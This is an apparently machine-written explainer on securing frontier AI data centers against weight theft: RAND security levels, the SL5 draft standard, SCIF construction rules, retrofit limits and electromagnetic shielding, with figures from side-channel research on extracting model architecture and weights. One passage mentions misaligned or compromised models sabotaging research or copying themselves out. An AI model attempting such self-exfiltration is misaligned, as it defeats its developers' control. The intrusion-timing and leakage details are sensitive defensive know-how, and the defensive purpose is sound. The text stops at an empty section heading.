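# Securing frontier AI data centers: upgrading existing halls or building new secure campuses

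## What a secure AI facility must withstand, and the three ways to get one

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable AI systems of its time. It is stored as a set of files in commercial data centers, whose designers cared mainly about uptime, heat and cost. Securing such a building means stopping both insiders and outsiders from copying, altering or destroying what its computers hold. This is hard when the attacker is the intelligence service of a powerful state. A company that wants this protection can upgrade the halls it already uses, install factory-built secure enclosures, or build a new site.

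### Inside a commercial AI data center

An AI data center keeps its servers in data halls, large rooms with rows of cabinets called racks. Many of the servers carry accelerators, chips that specialize in the arithmetic behind AI models. Very fast links join the accelerators inside a rack, and a second high-speed network joins the racks, so that tens of thousands of chips can work as one machine. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, divides the computing systems into four zones: one for computation, one for storage, one that deals with outside users, and a management zone from which administrators run the rest. The management zone connects to a small processor on each server's motherboard, which lets an administrator restart the server or change its low-level software remotely, independently of the operating system. An attacker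 who takes over the management zone therefore has a way into a great many machines at once.

Most of the rest of the building supplies the racks with power and cooling. Electricity comes in from the grid through transformers and switchgear, with batteries and generators in reserve. Air handlers, pumps and pipes carry the heat out, and in newer halls the coolant runs up to the chips. Separate control computers, known as operational technology, run the pumps and breakers. Optical fiber connects the site to the outside world. All these cables, pipes and ducts pass through the walls of the hall. The openings are of little concern to an operator focused on keeping servers running, but they make it harder to keep signals from escaping.

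Guards, the operator's technicians, electricians, cleaners and engineers from equipment suppliers all have reasons to be in the building. Guo and Tomlinson describe hardware failures at this density as daily and sometimes hourly, so a technician with a replacement part must be a common sight. The company that owns the model may not own the building. In a colocation data center the owner rents space to several customers, and even a single-owner cloud site usually serves many customers on shared equipment. Guo and Tomlinson call the result a three-way trust dilemma, in which users want their data kept private, the model's owner wants the model kept safe, and the operator has to protect the site from both.

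### Why the weights are worth stealing

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Building a model from scratch takes enormous computing power, data and know-how, but a thief who copies the weights needs only enough hardware to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which may be possible to infer from the weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the US research organization RAND and the source of most of the field's vocabulary, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Generating a thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, cost less than half a cent. At that price, GPT-4's training budget would have bought more than 15 trillion tokens. The thief also escapes the developer's monitoring and usage restrictions. By 2024, RAND counted at least one case,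 and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its day leaked irreversibly.

RAND also concentrated on weights because defenders have a fair chance of protecting them. The files run to terabytes, so copying them takes time and leaves traces, and few people need to read them in full. By contrast, an engineer can remember a model's architecture. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends the scheme to such research ideas, which appear in source code, documents and conversations, and which a spy may pick up from a single glance at a screen. Improving the building helps a lot in protecting weights, but less in protecting these ideas.

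The more recent *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) also calls for protecting research software, model inputs, which an attacker could poison, and model outputs, which an attacker could use to train an imitation. It focuses mainly on a laboratory that is close to automating AI research, where a model is more valuable for work inside the company than for serving customers. Such a laboratory would have to guard against sabotage as well as theft.

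### Five levels of protection

RAND grouped attack operations into five classes by their resources and skill, then defined a security level for each class as the measures needed to withstand it. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Operations it should stop | Physical measures in RAND's benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | The ordinary protection of a cloud provider's data center |
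| SL2 | Professional but opportunistic attackers making a moderate effort | Guards admit only authorized people; staff log visitors |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Guards or locks at all hours; frequent sweeps for intruders and hidden devices |
| SL4 | Most standard operations of leading state agencies, of the kind they can run more than 100 times a year | More guarding, a record of all access, no personal devices nearby, protection of stored weights from eavesdropping |
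| SL5 | Most of the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Supervision of everyone inside, rigorous device inspections, a completely isolated network |

RAND says a system at one of its first four security levels "can likely thwart" its attackers, but only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of them. It asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. In 2024 it judged SL5 "currently not possible", partly because some of the necessary equipment did not exist, and thought that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community.

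The roughly thirty experts RAND interviewed agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. At one extreme, some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker. At the other, some thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. If the second group is right, SL5 would delay an attack and make it more likely to be noticed, but do little else.

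AI companies do not publish which security level they have reached. In *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker gave a personal estimate that most frontier laboratories were at about the end of SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4.

### The attacker in numbers

Thiergart and colleagues describe the SL5 threat as an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, who spend years on the target with a budget of up to $1 billion and can use state infrastructure and access developed over decades. RAND reports that the US Defense Department allocated at least $3.7 billion to cyber operations in 2020. A billion dollars is more than a quarter of that, so only a handful of targets would ever attract such an effort.

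RAND points out that states develop their tools once and use them many times, so one more operation costs them far less than the tools did. A defender who takes the billion as the price of breaking in, and so assumes an attack would cost too much, is likely to be wrong.

RAND lists 38 ways of getting at weights, in nine categories. Many of them exploit software or stolen passwords, which a secure building does not prevent. The building matters for the others, in which attackers tap a cable, plant a device, pick up signals that leak from the equipment, or break in with weapons. The list goes as far as a military takeover. Strength in one category does not make up for weakness in another, so a secure building does little good if a second copy of the weights is poorly guarded elsewhere. The experts mostly agreed about the digital attacks but disagreed widely about the physical ones, especially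 leaked signals. This makes a secure facility hard to price, because the attacks that justify the most expensive construction are the ones experts disagree about most.

Insider threats now include AI models themselves. A misaligned model (one that pursues ends its developers did not intend) or a compromised model (one that an attacker has subverted) might sabotage research or try to copy itself out of the facility. Thiergart and colleagues think that defenses against spies would cover much of this threat, but their draft contains no measures specific to it.

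### Where the SL5 Standard comes from

The SL5 Standard is the closest thing to a published building code for this threat, but it is a first draft. Its six writers lead or work for the SL5 Task Force, which began in March 2025 inside the Institute for Security and Technology, a US nonprofit. According to the institute's page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the standard practice of AI companies falls short of SL5 and will probably still do so when AI systems start to automate AI research. The Task Force wants US laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

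Security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and colocation providers helped draft the standard. The acknowledgments include OpenAI's head of security, Anthropic's deputy head of security and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, though being named there does not imply endorsement. The standard is an overlay, a set of additions and settings, on SP 800-53, NIST's general catalog of security controls. It covers only what takes years to prepare, such as buildings and hardware, on the reasoning that these can't be added quickly once they are needed.

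Version 0.1 of the SL5 standard appeared in March 2026 as a "Preliminary Draft". *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) records an update on June 4, 2026, under the same version number, and no later version seems to be public as of early October. Its authors expect significant changes, so the draft's requirements reflect what a well-informed group currently thinks necessary, and a builder who treats them as settled is taking a risk.

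### What the draft borrows from government

For the building, Thiergart and colleagues rely on ICD 705, the US intelligence directive that governs how a sensitive compartmented information facility, or SCIF, is built and approved. A SCIF is a government room or building for the most closely held intelligence. The directive and its technical specifications cover walls, doors, alarms, soundproofing and the control of stray signals. The SL5 draft adopts only part of ICD 705, and how much depends on whether a laboratory fears only the theft of weights and encryption keys, or also sabotage, loss of research ideas and AI systems acting on their own. Thiergart and colleagues suspect that SL5 needs an updated directive, with supplements for AI data centers.

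Accreditation is the formal decision by a responsible authority that a facility meets its security standard. For a SCIF, a government authority makes that decision. In the SL5 draft, the laboratory's own chief security officer or site security manager makes it, and a vetting grade awarded by the company replaces the government clearance. These are large changes, because the officer reports to people who want the data hall open, and because RAND's SL5 benchmark calls for protection equivalent to the government's regime for top-secret compartmented intelligence. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can ever be good enough without government involvement. Under their draft, only people with the highest vetting grade could enter the protected area without an escort, two of them would have to be present at all times, and every supplier's engineer would be escorted throughout.

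TEMPEST is the US name for the study and control of signals that equipment leaks unintentionally and that can reveal data. The constantly changing currents in a working chip produce faint radio waves and ripples on the power line, and a sensitive enough receiver can sometimes recover information from them without access to the network. The countermeasures are mostly built into the facility, chiefly metal shielding and separate conditioning of the power supply, and Thiergart and colleagues want builders to include them in the design from the start as far as practicable.

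### What an ordinary certificate covers

Commercial operators already hold security credentials. ISO/IEC 27001 certifies that an organization has a proper system for managing information-security risks, and SOC 2 is an auditor's report on a service provider's controls. Both cover everyday physical access controls such as badges, locked doors and visitor records, and customers with ordinary business data have good reason to ask for them.

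The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compared these two and several others, including NIST's main frameworks and the Cloud Security Alliance's control lists, with the needs of a data center that trains frontier models. It found that the standards work well for the environments they were written for, which did not include AI training. They do not treat weights as a critical asset in their own right. Nor do they treat checkpoints that way, although these copies, which engineers save during training so that they can restart after a failure, are also portable copies of the model. The standards are designed for dangerous traffic that crosses the site boundary, where a firewall can inspect it, but in a training cluster the great majority of traffic runs between accelerators, on links with no inspection point. The report also found that, outside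 classified work, data center standards rarely call for buildings that adequately control leaked signals.

A hall can pass every audit its customers ask for and still have no defense against a receiver in a van across the street. The comparison covered only sites with one owner and one customer, and a shared colocation building would presumably do worse.

A federal standard may eventually fill the gap, but the current draft, NIST's SP 800-239 by Guo and Tomlinson, covers only the computing environment. It lists the site perimeter, the building, the power and cooling controls, the supply chain and the staff as necessary parts of security but leaves them to a separate effort. Guo and Tomlinson also acknowledge that established standards for AI data center security are lacking. NIST released the draft in July 2026 and took comments until September 25.

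Other standards are in preparation. NIST (2026) held a workshop on AI data centers on July 22 and 23, and its program lists a talk by RAND's Jair Aguirre on a RAND standard for SL3, the level that most laboratories are only now reaching if the estimate in *Security* is right. Luis Cosio of the SL5 Task Force spoke there on "AI705", an overlay on ICD 705 for frontier AI data centers, which seems to be the supplement that the SL5 draft calls for. RAND generally advises organizations to get one level working before they spend heavily on the next. It makes an exception for measures that take years, which a company in a hurry should start early. Buildings take years, so a laboratory still working through SL3 might sensibly start planning an SL5 building.

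### Three routes

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025), Sella Nevo judged that no existing facility or security plan could both make full use of frontier AI systems and defend them against a top-priority operation by a highly capable state. A company could lock the weights in a vault and never run them, or run them at full scale in a commercial hall without adequate protection against such an operation. Nevo also led RAND's 2024 study, so this is the same expert's view a year later, and he was arguing for a government-backed construction program to fix the problem. No independent group seems to have tested his claim.

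Based on public evidence, Nevo's judgement still stands. New documents have appeared since then, including the SL5 draft, SP 800-239 and the workshop papers, but there is no public record of a frontier-scale facility being built or converted to SL5. A classified one could exist without anyone outside knowing.

That leaves the company with three routes. A retrofit upgrades an existing data center, often while it runs. A modular enclosure is a secure rack, room or building section that is made in a factory and assembled on site. A purpose-built campus is a new site designed for high security from the start. Guo and Tomlinson argue that designing security in from the beginning costs less than adding it later, though they offer no figures. Their argument generally favors a purpose-built campus, but a company that already owns a working data center has to weigh that saving against the price and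 delay of a new one.

The routes can also be combined. A crew can assemble factory-made shielded rooms inside an old hall, and a new campus can consist largely of repeated modules. The SL5 draft allows protected and ordinary areas to share a building as long as no network connects them, and it allows the protected network to span several sites. A laboratory could therefore keep its weights on a new campus, upgrade an office in San Francisco for the researchers who work on them, and leave its ordinary customer business where it is.

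## What an existing site and building allow

A company that wants to protect its model weights in a data center it already runs is limited by the existing site and building. It can add fences, vehicle barriers, sensors, entry vestibules and guards while the servers keep running. It can also rebuild walls, replace doors, close up windows and protect roof openings, but that costs much more and usually means emptying the hall. It cannot move the public road, enlarge a plot with neighbors on every side, or inspect the ground under a slab that carries racks.

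### What comes with the land

Distance is the best protection against a truck bomb. Blast follows a cube-root rule, so a charge eight times as large produces the same peak pressure twice as far away. Barriers can stop a truck at the edge of the plot, but if the edge is 15 meters from the hall, the wall must withstand a blast from 15 meters away. Thiergart and colleagues want builders to consider the outer layers of security when they choose a site, but the owner of an existing data center has already chosen one, probably for its power and fiber.

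Distance also weakens leaked signals. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2020), the US construction manual for SCIFs, lets a government specialist order shielding if signals are still too strong at the edge of the area around the facility that its occupant can inspect. A hall on a large plot may therefore need less shielding than one beside a public sidewalk. The center also considers it critical to know who occupies adjacent buildings, and in a business park those occupants can change whenever a lease ends.

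An upgrade cannot change a building's location or who has already seen its drawings. NPSA's *Data centre physical perimeter and building risks for owners* (2023), guidance from the UK's protective security authority, advises owners of new data centers to keep sensitive design details off public planning portals. But the drawings of an existing hall have already passed through planning offices, contractors and perhaps customers.

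An existing hall was also built without anyone watching the builders. At some SCIFs abroad, the US government requires trained technicians to watch uncleared workers as they lay the main utilities and fill in the trenches. When an agency there extends a SCIF into space it has not controlled at the Secret level, the manual calls for "maximum demolition" of the new area first. These rules do not apply inside the United States, and a domestic retrofit could meet ICD 705 without them, but they are probably the better model for a hall that has to meet SL5. A cautious company could strip the hall to its structure before starting, but it could not dig up the ground beneath.

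### Delay has to outlast the response

NPSA recommends different approaches for attackers who use force and those who want to go unnoticed. Against force, the operator should deter, detect and delay, so that responders can step in before the loss happens. The site is therefore protected only if *D*, the time an intruder still needs after the first alarm, is greater than *R*, the time guards need to check the alarm and arrive. A thick wall adds to *D* only if the alarm sounds before the intruder has come through it.

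How long guards have to stop an intruder depends on where the first sensor is. Under the construction manual, an overseas SCIF that needs five minutes of protection against forced entry can use a wall reinforced with steel mesh or plywood. Suppose an intruder needs one minute to get from the fence to such a wall, five to break through, and two to pull the storage drives out of a rack. The one-minute and two-minute figures are assumptions, and a well-equipped team might be faster at all three steps.

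| First alarm | Time the intruder still needs | Guards take 5 minutes | Guards take 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the fence | 8 minutes | 3 minutes to spare | 7 minutes late |
| At the first blow to the wall | 7 minutes | 2 minutes to spare | 8 minutes late |
| Inside the hall | 2 minutes | 3 minutes late | 13 minutes late |

The SL5 draft calls for alarm sensors at all entry points and motion detection inside. An intruder who cuts through a wall away from any entry point would set off only the motion detector (the bottom row of the table). Sensors on the fence and wall are among the cheapest additions to an old site, and here they would help more than a stronger wall.

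The two response times in the table come from the draft, and which one applies depends on how the facility stores its secrets. Guards have 5 minutes to respond under open storage, where protected material stays out in the room, and 15 minutes under closed storage, where staff lock it in government-approved containers whenever the room is empty.

A hall of running servers can hardly count as closed storage, because the weights are in the memory of working machines and on the drives that feed them, and can't be locked in a safe at the end of a shift. The draft requires shielded racks for the systems that process protected models, but the shielding is meant to contain signals, not to resist forced entry. Round-the-clock staffing probably does not relax the limit either, since the US government sets five minutes for SCIFs abroad that never close. The 15-minute figure is more useful for backup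 drives and encryption keys, which can be kept in a safe in another room.

A five-minute response effectively requires guards on the site. A car averaging 50 kilometers an hour covers about 4 kilometers in that time, and less than 3 if checking the alarm and reaching the car take two minutes. With 15 minutes and the same two-minute delay, a security company or police station up to about 11 kilometers away could in theory respond, if neither traffic nor the attackers block the road.

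The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's rule for government sites is more lenient, allowing up to 15 minutes even for open storage if the site has "security in depth", meaning at least one approved outer layer. A fenced compound with a controlled gate can qualify, as can a building with its own access controls and alarms. The outer layer also lets the builder use the plain wall instead of the reinforced one. Thiergart and colleagues require outer layers but state the 5-minute limit for open storage without this allowance. That seems right for this attacker, since a fence might delay a trained team by a few seconds, which wouldn't make up for a weaker wall and a limit ten minutes longer.

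Even a prompt response fails if the guards cannot stop an armed team. A saboteur can cut a coolant hose in seconds, so all of the delay has to come before the hall. The rule is also of little use against spies, who succeed if nobody notices them. For that threat, NPSA reverses the order and advises starting barriers, access control and detection as close to the asset as possible, with the emphasis on detection. Motion detectors cannot help while technicians are working in the room, as they do every day in an AI hall, so detection then has to rely on the draft's rule that people work in pairs.

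The outlook for an old site is somewhat encouraging. Its worst permanent defects, a short distance to the road and a small plot, matter most against attacks by force, and the measures against espionage go around the racks, where the operator still has some freedom to make changes.

### A closed box inside an open hall

The SL5 draft requires every system with network access to protected information to be in a Red Zone. Thiergart and colleagues define this as an enclosure whose walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier. It has no windows unless a safety code requires them, and every entry and exit has a vestibule with interlocking doors.

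The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Physical and Technical Security Standards for Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), which put ICD 705 into practice, requires builders to attach walls, floor and ceiling solidly to each other. They may not anchor a wall to a raised floor or a false ceiling. A break-in has to leave visible evidence, even in the hidden spaces below a raised floor or above a false ceiling. This is presumably why the construction manual has crews finish and paint walls from the true floor to the true ceiling.

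The walls use mostly ordinary materials. The basic wall has three layers of ⅝-inch gypsum wallboard, one outside and two inside, on studs 16 inches apart, with sound insulation between the studs and sealant where the wall meets the slab. The stronger versions add half-inch plywood or steel mesh fixed to the studs every six inches. An existing wall of brick, concrete or cinder block can count if it is equally substantial, so the outer walls of an old data center may need little work. Floors and ceilings must resist force and block sound as well as the walls do. A concrete slab should meet that standard, but a thin metal roof probably won't.

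Many older halls have a raised floor, a deck of removable tiles on short steel legs, with cables and cold air running underneath. Overhead, trays, pipes and ducts may run below the roof with no ceiling to cover them. Both spaces make maintenance easier, but they also let a person or a cable pass between parts of the building out of sight.

Before fitting an enclosure into such a hall, engineers have to find everything that crosses the planned line of the wall. They can't rely on the drawings. *Retrofit and Modernization Strategies*, guidance from ASHRAE, a US-based society of heating and cooling engineers, describes the drawings of older facilities as frequently outdated and recommends tracing all piping and breaker connections by hand. The advice is meant to prevent cascading power failures, but an unrecorded pipe also leaves an unguarded opening in the enclosure.

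The crew then lifts the tiles along the line, moves what it can, and builds the wall from the concrete slab, through the raised floor and past the trays, to the structure above. If the roof is too weak to serve as the ceiling, the crew must build a new ceiling beneath it, around or below the existing pipes and ducts. Finally, the crew seals every remaining gap and fits sensors, doors and vestibules.

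Ducts are the most obvious problem. Any duct or vent larger than 96 square inches, about the size of a sheet of office paper, needs steel bars or a grille where it passes through the wall, plus an inspection port for checking them. Openings less than six inches across in one direction are exempt. By a rough calculation, air moving at 5 meters per second and warming by 12 degrees Celsius carries about 4.5 kilowatts through a 96-square-inch opening, less than the heat of a single old-fashioned rack. An operator who keeps the air handlers outside the enclosure will therefore need many large barred openings. Moving them inside leaves mainly water pipes to protect, but it takes up floor space and brings more maintenance staff into the room.

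The SCIF rule on bars exempts narrow openings because a person cannot fit through them, but a storage drive fits easily through a six-inch gap, and a few drives can hold a model. NPSA warns that people could use even small ducts to pass material out of a secure area, bypassing the checks at the door, and suggests covering the ducts with mesh. A data center that follows only the SCIF rule would leave this route open.

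Some government rules clash with ordinary data center design. Electrical utilities should enter a SCIF at a single point, but data centers often bring in power by two separate routes so that one failure won't stop the servers. Pipes and cables that serve other rooms may not cross a SCIF unless the accrediting official approves a remedy, but in old buildings they often run wherever there was space. A SCIF has one main entrance, plus the other exits that building codes require, which need alarms. The draft adds a vestibule to each exit, with interlocking doors that must still let people out in a fire. The large doors used to bring in racks need steel leaves, deadbolts on both sides and alarms.

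None of this seals the box against radio signals. The usual SCIF wall, which has foil between its layers, cannot match the shielding of a full six-sided metal enclosure, according to In Compliance Magazine, a trade publication for electronics engineers. The SL5 draft calls for the higher level of shielding at the racks that handle protected models.

Sources disagree on whether the servers can run during construction. In *Leasing SCIF Space*, Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore (2025), lawyers at Holland & Knight, warn tenants that they will not be able to renovate a SCIF while they occupy it. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence does allow construction in an operating SCIF if the workers are cleared or escorted, or if a barrier separates them from the secure area. The obstacle is therefore practical, since wall crews make dust, cut through cable routes and need the floor open. A company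 that wants to keep running would have to convert one hall at a time and move that hall's computing elsewhere in the meantime.

The rules may also change during the project. Stolley and colleagues describe a 2025 overhaul of ICD 705 that builds shielding into the walls, ceilings and doors and would require a complete rebuild of many existing SCIFs, perhaps most. But Cushman & Wakefield's *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission* (2026) reports that a government memo of May 4, 2026 withdrew the requirement for contractors to file upgrade plans, that version 1.5.1 of the specifications still applies, and that a coming revision will not exempt existing facilities. The later account is probably the better guide to the current rules. Both firms earn money from clients who have to rebuild, though, so neither firm is a neutral judge of how much rebuilding the revision will require.

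Government facilities have some protection from such changes. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), the text of ICD 705, allowed agencies to keep running the SCIFs they had under the older rules until the next accreditation. An AI company that accredits its own hall could choose which version to follow. But installing foil-lined wallboard in 2027 would be unwise if the revision turns out to require more, since shielding costs significantly more after construction than during it, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

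### Weight, height and heat

A hall with room for a secure enclosure could still be unsuitable for AI. According to ASHRAE, designers of traditional data centers planned for air-cooled racks drawing 5 to 10 kilowatts each. Racks for AI training now often draw more than 100 kilowatts, and a fully loaded liquid-cooled rack can weigh more than 1,800 kilograms.

ASHRAE also recommends a rack at least 750 millimeters wide and 1,200 millimeters deep, to fit pipes and thicker cables. A rack of that size weighing 1,800 kilograms puts 2,000 kilograms per square meter on the floor beneath it. With 1.2-meter aisles between the rows, the average over the whole floor is about 1,000 kilograms per square meter. If the rack stands on four feet, each carries 450 kilograms, and on a raised floor a foot may rest near the middle of a tile. ASHRAE advises an engineering review of the raised floor and says racks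 above 1,500 kilograms may need stronger supports or steel plates to spread the load.

Security works add to the load on the building. At normal densities, three layers of wallboard weigh a little over 30 kilograms per square meter. A concrete slab can easily carry that, but a light roof already holding sprinklers, trays and pipes may not, so the new ceiling may need its own frame. A vault, the strongest construction in the US manual, needs eight inches of reinforced concrete on all sides, and a concrete lid of that thickness weighs nearly 500 kilograms per square meter. Where the structure rules out concrete, the manual allows quarter-inch steel plate, which cuts the lid to about 50 kilograms per square meter, plus the beams. Stolley and colleagues warn that some older buildings cannot structurally support a SCIF retrofit, even though a SCIF normally contains no two-ton racks.

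A secure hall needs to be much taller than its racks. A rack is a little over 2 meters tall, and power lines, cable trays and coolant pipes can easily take up another meter above it. The hall also needs a raised floor, a new ceiling with its frame, and enough space above that ceiling for someone to check it for holes. Together these require perhaps 4.5 to 5 meters of clear height, though this is a rough estimate and shielded racks could increase it. Former offices and upper floors will often be too low.

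Removing the raised floor would solve several of these problems. The racks could stand on the slab, the hall would gain height, and there would be no hidden space underneath to inspect. However, ASHRAE recommends running new coolant pipes under the floor when retrofitting raised-floor halls, because this avoids complex structural work overhead. That makes sense for an ordinary operator, but it puts pipes in the space where tampering is hardest to see. An operator who wants both AI hardware and an ICD 705 enclosure probably has to run the pipes overhead, even though that is harder.

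Liquid-cooled halls still need air handlers. ASHRAE estimates that 10 to 30 percent of the heat still goes into the air, from memory, power supplies, storage and network equipment. For a 100-kilowatt rack that is 10 to 30 kilowatts, at least as much as an old rack's total heat output. Operators of an old hall therefore can't replace each old rack with a new one, even after installing liquid cooling, and they have to keep the ducts that make the enclosure hard to seal.

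Denser racks have an advantage, though, because they need less floor space for the same power. A hall with 10 megawatts for its racks could feed 1,000 of them at 10 kilowatts each, or 100 at 100 kilowatts. Those 100 racks would cover about 90 square meters, plus aisles. The company could then build the secure enclosure in one corner instead of around the entire hall, leaving room for vestibules, cooling equipment, and a corridor from which guards can inspect the outside of the enclosure's walls.

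The electrical system would still need work, because chips in an AI cluster tend to speed up and slow down together. ASHRAE reports that the chips can briefly draw up to 50 percent more than their rated power, which could trip breakers sized for steadier loads. It recommends fast energy storage close to the racks. That equipment also takes up space, and if it is inside the enclosure, its maintenance staff would also need an escort.

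Older halls suit some kinds of AI work better than others. ASHRAE expects that inference, running a finished model to produce answers, can often move into existing facilities with fairly modest changes, while training needs the highest densities. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires each Weight Enclave, the isolated part of the network where systems touch protected weights directly, to fit within a single facility. It also limits the bandwidth out of the enclave so strictly that larger transfers have to travel on encrypted physical media. A company therefore can't easily combine several small old sites into one large training cluster, but it might reasonably use one for inference or for researchers who need direct access to the weights.

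Halls built since about 2024 for liquid-cooled accelerators avoid most of the problems of weight and heat, because they are designed for heavy racks and already have coolant pipes and enough power. But a training cluster can occupy the whole room, so the enclosure has to surround all of it. The pipes and power lines also cross every line where a wall might go, and very expensive chips sit idle during construction. The best time for the work is probably when the operator replaces one generation of accelerators with the next, since the racks have to come out anyway.

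## Shielding against electromagnetic leakage

Wallboard and plywood walls can keep people out of a data hall, but most radio waves pass through them. Blocking the waves takes a continuous metal enclosure around the equipment, and one badly fitted door can make it ineffective. Because metal is hard to add to a finished building, the owner of an existing hall needs to know how much information the equipment's emissions leak before deciding how much shielding to buy.

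### How computing equipment leaks

Each transistor in a chip draws a small pulse of current when it switches, and these pulses produce the faint radio waves that TEMPEST protections are meant to contain. Engineers call this leakage an electromagnetic side channel because it carries information out by an unintended path.

Different operations draw current in different patterns, so an eavesdropper can tell from the rhythm of the signal what sort of work the chip is doing and for how long. The numbers in the calculation also affect the signal, because a result that flips many bits draws slightly more current than one that flips few. This effect is so small that a single recording gives almost no information about any one number, and an eavesdropper needs a great many recordings to infer its likely value statistically. This is why researchers have been able to work out a model's structure from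 across a room, while recovering its weights has usually required a sensor almost touching the chip.

### What researchers have recovered from AI chips

*Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2021) showed that the magnetic field of a graphics processor (GPU), the most common kind of AI accelerator, reveals much of a network's structure. *Peering Inside the Black-Box* (Xiao, Feng and colleagues, 2026) extended the range to several meters, even through walls, and recovered the architecture. Popular Science's *How hackers can break into AI servers with an off-the-shelf antenna* reports up to 97.6 percent accuracy for the layer structure. Labs that keep their architectures secret should take this attack seriously, though it doesn't reveal the weights.

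Weights have been much harder to get. The survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) describes BarraCUDA, an attack on a small Nvidia GPU for embedded devices. The attack required physical access to the chip, knowledge of the architecture, inputs chosen by the researchers and about 15 million recordings over 10 days. In *Kraken* (2026), Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues cut the number of recordings to between 100,000 and 300,000 on a newer small GPU. They recovered the 288 weights in the first layer of a network with only two layers, whereas a large language model has billions or trillions of weights.

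Horvath and colleagues also tried the attack from a distance, with an antenna one meter from a consumer graphics card, behind glass, while the card ran a language model of about a billion weights. They assumed the eavesdropper already knew seven of the eight weights that the chip combines in one step, and tried to identify the eighth from 5,106 possible values. After 2 million recordings, the correct value ranked first in one test, fifth in another and twelfth in a third. They call exploiting this leakage "not yet practical" and think metal shielding would solve the problem. Shielding does not protect against the close-up attack, where the attacker has already reached the chip.

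Prompts and answers may be easier targets because they are short. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) covers extracting both from language models on edge devices, which are small computers outside data centers.

No published experiment seems to have recovered weights from a data center accelerator in a working rack, but that is weak evidence that such an attack is infeasible. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, an Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) study that drew on 21 experts, concludes that today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against side channels, and notes that secret chip designs make it hard for independent researchers to check. A state agency with years to work on an attack would presumably do better than a university team.

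A hall may also be a harder target than a desktop computer, because each accelerator holds only a slice of a large model, its neighbors emit similar signals, and an outsider may not know the inputs. Horvath and colleagues add that their close-up attack relied on feeding in convenient numbers, which the first stage of a language model prevents. But thousands of chips working in step might make the overall timing pattern of the computation easier to detect.

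### Decibels and the NSA specification

Engineers rate a shield by its shielding effectiveness:

SE = 20 log₁₀(E₁/E₂)

Shielding effectiveness in decibels (dB) is 20 log₁₀(E₁/E₂), where E₁ is the field strength at a point without the shield and E₂ is the field strength at the same point with it. A 20 dB shield cuts the field to a tenth of its strength. A 100 dB shield cuts the field to one hundred-thousandth and the power to one ten-billionth.

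The usual benchmark is the US National Security Agency's *Specification for Shielded Enclosures* (1994), known as NSA 94-106, which covers frequencies from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz. *RFI Shielding Principles* (2015), a guide from the door maker Krieger Specialty Products, lists the NSA 94-106 values beside those of NSA 73-2A, an older specification for foil-lined rooms.

| Type of field | Frequency | NSA 94-106 | NSA 73-2A (foil) |
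|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic | 1 kHz | 20 dB | 10 dB |
| Magnetic | 10 kHz | 56 dB | 20 dB |
| Magnetic | 100 kHz | 90 dB | 30 dB |
| Magnetic | 1 MHz | 100 dB | 40 dB |
| Electric | 1 kHz | 70 dB | no value |
| Electric | 10 kHz to 10 MHz | 100 dB | 50 dB |
| Radio waves | 100 MHz to 1 GHz | 100 dB | 50 dB |
| Radio waves | 10 GHz | 100 dB | no value |

The figures at the top of the table are low because metal absorbs low-frequency fields less effectively. In copper, a 1 GHz field weakens by about 8.7 dB every 2 micrometers, so even thin foil absorbs nearly all of it. At 1 kHz, the same weakening takes 2 millimeters of copper, so foil absorbs very little. A room that has to meet the magnetic requirements therefore needs thick metal, usually steel.

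The upper limit may matter more for AI, because the fastest copper links in current AI racks carry signals at tens of gigahertz, well above the range covered by NSA's 1994 specification. Passing the specification doesn't show how a room performs at those frequencies, so a company worried about them would have to write its own additional test.

### Seams, doors and upkeep

At high frequencies, a shield usually leaks through gaps rather than through the metal itself. By a common rule of thumb, a slit half a wavelength long, which is 15 millimeters at 10 GHz, gives no protection, and a slit 1.5 millimeters long limits the shield to about 20 dB at that spot. Builders therefore have to join the sheets so that metal touches metal along every edge.

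The three main ways to shield a room are to tape overlapping foil to ordinary walls, clamp factory-made steel panels together, and weld steel sheets into a single box. Krieger Specialty Products lists attenuation of more than 50 dB for foil when new, more than 100 dB for clamped panels and more than 120 dB for welded rooms, and warns that all three degrade with age. Later alterations can also ruin a shield that once passed testing.

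Doors wear fastest, because people use them every day and the contact strips around the frame have to close perfectly each time. Krieger promises more than 60 dB of attenuation at most frequencies for its better doors. That would be enough for a foil room but not for one built to NSA 94-106, where the lowest reading anywhere sets the rating for the room. The Unified Facilities Guide Specifications' *Radio Frequency Shielded Enclosures, Welded Type* (2011), a template for US government building contracts, therefore includes tests of how a door carries weight, whether it sags and whether it still closes.

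NSA requires testers to test all the way around the door frame and at every air duct, filter and reachable joint, plus at least one spot for every 180 square feet of surface, including the floor and ceiling. The builder must guarantee the shielding rating for five years, and the room must hold it that long without anyone retightening its bolts. Krieger recommends testing before crews install wall coverings, raised floors and false ceilings, while they can still reach a bad seam.

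### Rack, room or building

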